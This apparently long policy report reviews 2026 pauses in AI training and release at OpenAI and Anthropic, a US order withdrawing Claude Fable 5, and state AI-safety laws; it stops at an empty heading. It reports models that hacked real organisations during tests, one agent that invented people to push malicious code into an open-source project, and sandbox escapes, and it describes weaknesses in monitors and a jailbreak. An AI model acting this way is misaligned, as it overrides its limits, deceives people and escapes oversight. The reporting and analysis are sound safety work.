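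Before the breach, OpenAI had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. The new monitoring, which has a 20% overhead, covers all of these for OpenAI's most capable models. Fortune (2026) reports that the system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious, and that staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the work. A dangerous run could therefore continue for an hour after the system first detected a problem.

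Software can try thousands of commands in an hour, but OpenAI's one-hour limit would still have been a big improvement on what happened at Anthropic. Test sessions in which Claude models reached real computer systems lasted between 10 and 34 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). However, OpenAI's rule depends on the monitors noticing the problem, and they rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, which isn't always an accurate account of its goals.

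### How Astra was released

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, about six weeks after the breach, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI therefore never publicly described a model as both Critical and too dangerous to sell.

The company gave no launch date in that announcement, but Astra was on sale as GPT-6 Astra by late September, within about seven weeks of the first warning. It is impossible to say how much of that time was delay, because OpenAI had never published the original launch date.

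OpenAI's release plan set stricter limits for accounts that looked risky. It also included monitors to detect when Astra exceeded its instructions. If they detected this in ChatGPT or in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the user might have to approve the action before Astra could continue. For customers who connected their own software to the model, the task would stop.

Only a small group of testers would get Astra's strongest hacking abilities at first, with more security professionals to follow. OpenAI accepted that these limits would also block some legitimate defensive security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It expected the safeguards to interrupt harmless tasks too. So even after the pause ended, OpenAI's caution made the product it sold less convenient than it could have been.

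### OpenAI's second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused training of its most capable models, for 11 days, until 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments during the pause. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training without internet access.

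One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. Its developers had fixed the error in February without realising it was a security risk, but hadn't yet released a version with the fix. An attacker could have used the flaw to run programs on other people's computers, so the pause also made the internet a little safer for people with no connection to OpenAI.

The second incident came within weeks of OpenAI deciding that its systems were secure enough to restart the large run. Even if that run wasn't involved, the first round of security work had evidently left gaps. METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards.

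The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a third of the time between the Hugging Face breach and 1 October. They substantially interrupted the training they covered, but OpenAI could still do other research and sell its products.

On 28 September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about the model. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than its predecessor in completing tasks, and OpenAI was worried that it would also act without permission.

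Waiting put OpenAI at a commercial disadvantage, because Anthropic, its main rival, had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier and many customers would have compared the two models. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and went more than a month without a new flagship, until GPT-6.2 Astra reached customers in November.

Outside scientists mostly approved of OpenAI's decision but wanted someone else to check it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the delay and called for independent oversight of such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, found it strange that people were debating the decision at all, since nobody would debate whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had published too little for outsiders to tell how likely the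 model was to cause harm.

### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its Claude models had also hacked into the real systems of three organisations during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an error in an outside company's test environment had connected the models to the internet.

A few days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised behaviour in its own tests. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their hacking safeguards. It counted 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs, 17 of them involving Claude Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer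 refused, and the institute found no real-world harm.

On 14 August, Anthropic argued that no pause on its most capable models would be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI described a pause of its own on 18 August. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused too.

Accounts differ on what Anthropic stopped, but they are compatible, and the company probably paused both training and testing. Nolan reports that it paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* instead describes a halt to outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and a brief pause in some internal testing.

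If the training pause lasted several weeks, it must have begun by 14 August or very soon afterwards. Anthropic may have meant that a pause wasn't strictly necessary but taken one as a precaution. Still, anyone at OpenAI who read the August statement would have concluded that Anthropic was training at full speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, companies hold back more easily when they can see each other doing so. Anthropic may have hidden the pause from OpenAI, the rival that most needed to know about it.

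The incidents happened during safety evaluations, in which testers often remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. Halting those evaluations prevents further accidents but also delays the discovery of dangerous abilities. Anthropic resumed outside testing with tighter controls, but it didn't give the UK institute access to its next model, Mythos 5.1, before launch. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had been left out, and similar American organisations did get access.

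Anthropic used the time to cut off most internet traffic from its computing clusters. It also built a system that blocks a model's attempt to escape from a test, ends the task and then alerts a person. Blocking first is safer than waiting for a person to decide, although false alarms will interrupt legitimate work more often.

Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Product teams paused work on new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security targets before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). These targets are a more concrete condition for resuming than a general promise to improve security, though Anthropic set them itself.

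The pause didn't keep Anthropic's products off the market for long. The company launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September, one day after disclosing the pause, and released Opus 5.5 to the public three weeks later.

### The delays Anthropic announced in November

On 30 November, Amodei described three separate delays, which some news reports merged. In his essay, the six-week delay applies to pretraining. According to the passage that Tech Trenches quotes, Anthropic will start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reports it this way. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, mistakenly applied the six weeks to the release of the company's latest model.

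Amodei didn't say how long the other two stops lasted. Anthropic had paused the general release of some new frontier models because its misuse filters weren't good enough for those models. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei didn't name the models, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier, so customers may hardly have noticed the stops.

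Anthropic delayed pretraining because it wanted time to protect its model weights against theft and to improve alignment, the degree to which its models behave as people intend. According to Amodei, no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

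Anthropic alone will decide whether it has done enough to start the pretraining run in January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if necessary. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run start. That criticism was fair for earlier pauses, but METR's staff inside Anthropic may now be able to check when pretraining starts and whether the company finished the promised security work.

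Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying the pretraining of a new model, almost certainly the same one, by more than a month. It listed the delay as a business risk that could cost it revenue and leave it behind competitors. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the delay to the public as evidence of responsible behaviour. Both descriptions can be true, and the prospectus makes it more likely that the delay is real, because a company can face legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus.

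Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It is hard to say how much the essay contributed, because the stock was joining major indexes and index funds had to buy it that day. A delay in pretraining also doesn't reduce sales until the following year, when the model would otherwise have come out.

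A six-week delay is a large part of the typical lead of one American AI company over another, which Amodei put at a few months at most. It is much smaller relative to Anthropic's speedup. If METR is right that the pace has doubled, Anthropic would have to stop improving its models for 26 weeks of every year to return to its old average speed. Even at the bottom of METR's range, 1.3 times the old speed, it would have to stop for about 12 weeks. The delay also affects only pretraining, and Anthropic can keep improving existing models during it.

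Anthropic also announced that after training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research into making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment. The wait would give staff time to find problems before the model could influence its successors. Safety research is exempt, but it is often hard to distinguish from capability research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

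### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

No comparable stop is publicly known at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Google and Meta have both disclosed incidents that could have prompted one. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company after a mistake by an outside tester. Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, guessing passwords in one case and finding login details in a public repository in the other two.

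KTVU reports that Google published this only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Google and the other companies could therefore also have paused some work without telling anyone. If any of them did, its rivals had no way of knowing and no reason to slow down in response.

OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses even though they depend on selling AI, while Google and Meta, which could most easily afford a pause, did not. This weakens the argument that companies keep going because they can't afford to stop. One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic had worse or more visible incidents. Another is that they employ more people who would object if nothing changed.

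In September, Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company, endorsed Amodei's call for pacing. He added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model from the public would do little to prevent incidents like those of the summer, which mostly happened inside companies or during tests.

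### Whether the companies put safety first

The main cases of 2026 partly support both a generous reading, that OpenAI and Anthropic put safety ahead of profit when it mattered, and a more cynical one, that they stopped only after public incidents, only briefly, and only when their rivals had slowed down too.

| Stop | What prompted it | Length | The main rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, February–June | Signs of dangerous ability | About 4 months | No known slowdown |
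| OpenAI pauses some training, July–August | Hugging Face breach | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Anthropic said it needed no pause |
| OpenAI slows Astra, August | Test results | Under 2 months | Anthropic said it needed no pause |
| Anthropic pauses some training, August | Claude incidents | Several weeks | OpenAI had paused too |
| OpenAI pauses its most advanced training, September | A model reached the internet | 11 days | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 |
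| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Next flagship came in November | Anthropic was selling Opus 5.5 |
| Anthropic delays some releases, autumn | Inadequate misuse filters | Not published | Not clear |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | No specific incident | At least 6 weeks | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra |

Each time a company paused training that was already under way, a model had first reached systems it was supposed to stay out of. When companies held back a particular model, they mostly did so because of their own tests or concerns. So these companies sometimes act without an accident, but they seem to have needed one before interrupting training.

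This may have more to do with whether companies notice a danger than with whether they are willing to stop. A company tests a model thoroughly before release, and someone then has to approve the launch. Training had fewer such checkpoints, at least until the summer. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour as severe as it later found, so it could not have stopped in response.

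Still, Anthropic had some warning. In its April risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and conceded that this standard of work would not be good enough for more capable models. It began moving engineers to security that month, but there is no sign that it paused any training until models had broken into other people's systems. OpenAI had safeguards in its products that it believes would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but it hadn't applied them to its own tests.

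The incidents may also have influenced decisions that companies attributed to test results. OpenAI warned about Astra less than three weeks after admitting responsibility for the breach. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra about a week after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without permission, and one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A company with no recent scandal might have judged the same evidence more leniently.

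The September incident is better evidence that OpenAI resumed too early the first time than the length of the stops, since two weeks may be all the work needed. On the day OpenAI described its first pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of great urgency to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company was evidently thinking about competitors while it decided how long to wait.

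The claim about rivals is the weakest part of the cynical reading. When OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic was publicly saying that it didn't need one itself. During its second pause, OpenAI postponed its response to a better model that Anthropic had just released. The claim fits Anthropic's August pause somewhat better, because OpenAI had stopped much of its training by then. But Anthropic also delayed its next pretraining run, and no one else had made a similar promise.

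OpenAI and Anthropic had other reasons to look careful. Both were preparing to go public, and Nolan suggests that they were competing to appear more attentive to safety without slowing down enough to lose customers. Tech Trenches points out that each of Anthropic's warnings in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event. This is weak evidence that the timing was planned, because Anthropic had so many of both that almost any date would have been close to one.

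OpenAI also had to keep its staff. By mid-August, several people with responsibility for safety had left:

- **Johannes Heidecke** was the head of safety systems.
- **Joshua Achiam**, the chief futurist, had previously led work on keeping the company to its mission.
- **Sandhini Agarwal** had led AI safety teams.
- **Chloé Bakalar**, the head of ethics, stayed less than a year.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused. That is plausible, since people with these skills can easily find work at a competitor, but it is hard to verify without knowing why the four left. Departures can also weaken a company's ability to stop, because they remove people with the experience and standing to object. OpenAI, however, kept the role of head of safety systems, and Heidecke's successor, Jain, publicly defended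 holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

Nobody outside management is known to have ordered any of these stops. There is no public sign that OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust had to overrule a chief executive, so we can't tell from these cases whether either body could. The cases suggest that safety staff can sometimes get a launch postponed when management will listen.

The published cases are also a biased sample. A company that repairs a model during testing may never announce it, which makes companies look less careful than they are. A company that ignores a bad result certainly won't announce that either, which makes them look more careful. Outsiders can't tell which omission is more common, though evaluators working inside the companies may eventually be able to.

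Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi sees no explanation of how Anthropic would discover this or why it would then stop. The stops so far don't show whether it would, because the companies could expect to recover from all of them. Anthropic waited four months with Mythos when it believed it had a lead of several months, and most later delays of known length were shorter than the usual gap between American rivals. OpenAI came closest to a stop it might not recover from when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra while a stronger competitor was already on sale, but it had a replacement on the market in less than two months.

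## Case reports: stops that governments ordered

OpenAI and Anthropic decided when those stops began and ended. But on 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company wanted to keep on sale. No government had previously banned an advanced model from a domestic developer outright, according to Japan Today's *U.S. order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism*. Officials first asked Anthropic to take the models down and then ordered it to, so the case shows how one company responded to a request and then an order within a day.

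### The release and Amazon's warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday, 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

The government must have known the launch was coming. Federal agencies had already been experimenting with Mythos, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had given notice of the release several times and the government hadn't objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Officials had no standing power to block it. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June only invited companies to share new models with the government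 up to 30 days before release.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused Pentagon contract terms that would have allowed its models to be used for "any lawful purpose", because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic is fighting in court. Anthropic then added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Amazon's warning may therefore have triggered a decision that some officials already wanted.

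Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought this up on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. At least five other companies had called officials by Friday morning.

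Friday then went roughly as follows, in Eastern Time:

| Time on 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable, by their account |
| 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by a company source's account |
| 2:30 pm | The deadline passes with the models still online |
| 5:21 pm | A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrives |
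| About 10 pm | Both models are offline for everyone |

Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic shut out Americans too. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei called Lutnick that night and said the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. His reply suggests that Anthropic was not exaggerating the order's effect to make a point.

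### Asked, then ordered

The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. An official quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours".

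In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic says that the first call included no details, only a request to pull Fable within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was easy to reach. An official says Anthropic told the government he was at a wellness retreat, and the company's source denies there was a retreat.

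The main facts are the same in both accounts. Anthropic disagreed with the request and kept the models online for more than four hours after the 1 pm call. It complied only when it had to, taking the models down within five hours of receiving the letter. It might have withdrawn them voluntarily if officials had shown it convincing evidence or given it more time.

Anthropic had good reason to obey the letter. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties, and the company had filed confidentially to go public earlier that month, shortly after investors had valued it at $965 billion. Defying a federal order would have endangered the company, so its obedience is weak evidence that it puts safety ahead of sales.

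Some weeks earlier, the government had made a smaller request, asking Anthropic to cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so promptly. Losing one customer did Anthropic little harm, and it didn't have to concede that its safeguards had failed.

OpenAI's response to a request later in June is harder to interpret. The administration asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, although Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". The limited preview began on 26 June, and the general release came 13 days later, on 9 July.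 Fable was offline for the first five of those days, but OpenAI kept waiting for the other eight, when customers could use Fable again.

OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that a White House official said "no such permission is required or granted". But the government had just forced the best models of OpenAI's main rival off the market. At a congressional hearing that month, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, made the threat almost explicit. He said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process (S&P Global, 2026).

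So OpenAI's cooperation doesn't show how it would treat a request that carried no penalty. It might have cooperated anyway, because a source told Axios that the company had already been working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's withdrawal. Delaying a launch is also much easier than recalling a product that people are already using.

### The talks and the return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, 14 June. Two days later the talks were deadlocked. According to a US official, the company wanted to prove it had already solved the problem, but the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, weren't satisfied with its changes and asked for more.

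On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes him as determining that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to customers worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 initially returned only to a set of American organisations.

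Anthropic's main technical change was a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*. The filter also blocks more coding requests that are harmless, and these go to the less capable Opus 4.8 instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes user complaints about restricted coding and blocked questions on basic biology. The stop thus led to a somewhat stricter product that was less useful to some customers.

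In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promises to give government testers earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with computing power and help from its staff. It promises a new team to watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale is based on how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it leaves to the attacker, and how easily others could find it. Officials and Anthropic had no agreed scale in June, so they had to argue about the severity of Amazon's finding under a deadline. Lutnick's public explanation for lifting the controls also set no standard. According to Bove (2026), he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic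 to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which gives the next company little idea of what it would have to fix.

### How strong the evidence was

The government argued that Fable had put a dangerous tool within reach of the public. Sacks wrote that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Semafor, quoted by Nolan, reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but couldn't establish the basis for it. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised the matter with the company.

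On the day of the order, another official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. That reason hardly depends on the jailbreak, so if it was the real motive, fixing Fable's filter wouldn't have been enough to end the lockdown.

Anthropic responded by testing other models, and reported that weaker ones could find the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable had found. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how to exploit one of those flaws, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the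 old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI found the first fixes inadequate, though testers can consider safeguards strong and still want them improved.

On the public evidence, the finding looks minor. Anthropic was testing its own product and badly wanted it back on sale, but its evidence is much more specific than anything the government has published. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments, but when members asked about the analysis, he referred them to CAISI. The letter came little more than a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent, which left very little time for an independent assessment.

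The government's broader worry is easier to defend. Anthropic had said for months that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and only safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. One company had partly bypassed those safeguards within three days, so officials could reasonably fear that someone else would find a worse gap. This would also explain why they took no action against GPT-5.5, even though it could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. In their view, it was less capable overall, so a complete failure of its safeguards would matter less.

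In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic pointed out that probably no developer can make a model that resists every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had called for such a power days earlier, with protections against political favouritism. Some bills in Congress would create a standing power to stop models.

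It is reasonable to suspect that favouritism influenced the order. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), couldn't tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or was simply extreme about national security. Bessent's role suggests otherwise. He received Jassy's warning and had earlier worked with the White House chief of staff to re-engage with Anthropic, according to Axios.

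### Whether the order was legal

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a certain export. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public comment. Commerce often sends such letters to chip makers about sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented. Kessler told Congress that the letter needed no review by other departments. It can therefore be issued nearly as fast as a purpose-built emergency stop, but nobody outside Commerce has to check the evidence first.

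The central legal question is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But Fable's users only send requests to a server and receive answers, never the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call this a release, because the bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that the rules don't cover. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the existing controls don't cover it.

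Commerce could argue that a model's output may be controlled technology if it contains information needed for a cyberattack, as Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. It could also argue that foreign developers can train their own models on Fable's answers and copy some of its abilities. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that the letter targeted the models themselves, not particular answers, and that under the bureau's rules the mere possibility of extracting technology isn't a release.

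The letter's legal citations are also odd. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and could also conflict with free-speech protections for computer code, but Rozenshtein calls the authority plausible.

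Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Lawsuits are slow, so a government with doubtful legal authority can probably still make a company stop for two or three weeks. A stop of many months would give the company time and a strong financial reason to fight it in court.

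### Orders in other countries

Other governments have mostly acted over privacy or abusive images, not dangerous abilities. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there almost at once. The service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI explained its use of personal data more clearly, gave people a way to object to training on their data, and added an age check. OpenAI could comply by blocking connections from Italy, so ChatGPT stayed available elsewhere. Anthropic might have been able to keep serving Americans if Lutnick had restricted Fable by location instead of nationality, but he evidently didn't want to do that.

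In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. xAI tightened its rules on such images, and both countries restored access within a month. The governments imposed the blocks themselves, so the case is little evidence of whether xAI would have obeyed an order to withdraw Grok. It suggests that losing access to a market can lead a company to change its product.

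A company with less at stake in a country may reject its authority. When the Italian regulator questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek about personal data in January 2025, the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The regulator then ordered a block. The United States has far more leverage over Anthropic and OpenAI because their offices, their executives and much of their computing are within its reach.

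### Ordering a halt to training

Fable was easy to stop because it ran on servers that Anthropic could cut off, and any customer could see within minutes that it was gone. But people outside a company can't easily see whether a training run has stopped. Anthropic's rivals learned of its August pause only from its announcement. A government that ordered such a pause would need inspectors inside the company, or information from whoever supplies its computers, to check that training had stopped.

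The June order locked foreign employees out of the two models for two weeks, but it didn't stop Anthropic from training new models. Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Export controls are even less useful against open-weight models, which have so far not been subject to licensing requirements, as Reddie notes.

Anthropic also gave up less in June than a general halt would require. Fable had been on sale for only three days, Opus 4.8 remained available, and the company told customers from the first evening that it expected to restore access soon. An order to withdraw every Claude model, or to stop training for months, would be a much harder test of whether it would comply.

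Acting on poor evidence could make later stops harder. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage companies from being open with the government about their models. Amazon employees were already joking that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic. Officials would depend even more on this openness to catch a danger during training, because outsiders can't test a model its developer hasn't shared.

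## Laws and bills: who could require tests or trigger an emergency stop

The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline in June using export rules written for other purposes. Congress still hasn't given officials a clearer power to stop a model. Two American bills would create one for emergencies, but neither has passed. Some laws now require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the European Union can order a model off its market.

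### State laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

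The law lets the company choose which tests to run and how long to spend on them. When the company releases a model, it must summarise the results and state how far outsiders were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. If a company's framework promises to hold back a dangerous model and the company releases it anyway, California's attorney general can sue. But the company can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, which are hard to break. It is unclear whether California could penalise OpenAI for breaking its Preparedness Framework, since the company wrote a separate document to comply with the new laws.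 Either way, it would be illegal for OpenAI to mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. By the rough estimate used earlier, delaying a model by a month would cost Anthropic $2.8 billion, so the fine alone is no reason to wait. A lawsuit could still hurt a company by making its internal messages public.

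California can't order a company to stop a model under SB 53. Earlier proposals included a "kill switch" and outside audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Legislators passed one such bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and later signed the narrower SB 53. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test and hurt nobody. A reportable incident generally has to involve death, injury or enormous damage, or a model that deceives its own developer outside a test designed to provoke deception.

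OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company opposed Californian AI legislation in 2024, so this is a reversal. The requirement would oblige OpenAI's rivals to pay for monitoring that OpenAI already does.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can add reporting rules. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

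An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act was much closer to a stop rule. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that they themselves judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the fines were ten times higher than in the final law. The final law forbids large developers to build or run a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, not safety. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

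Illinois's law, which also takes effect in January 2027, goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. The audits don't begin until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. An auditor could find that a company had skipped tests it promised in its framework, but probably not until months after the release.

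### The European Union

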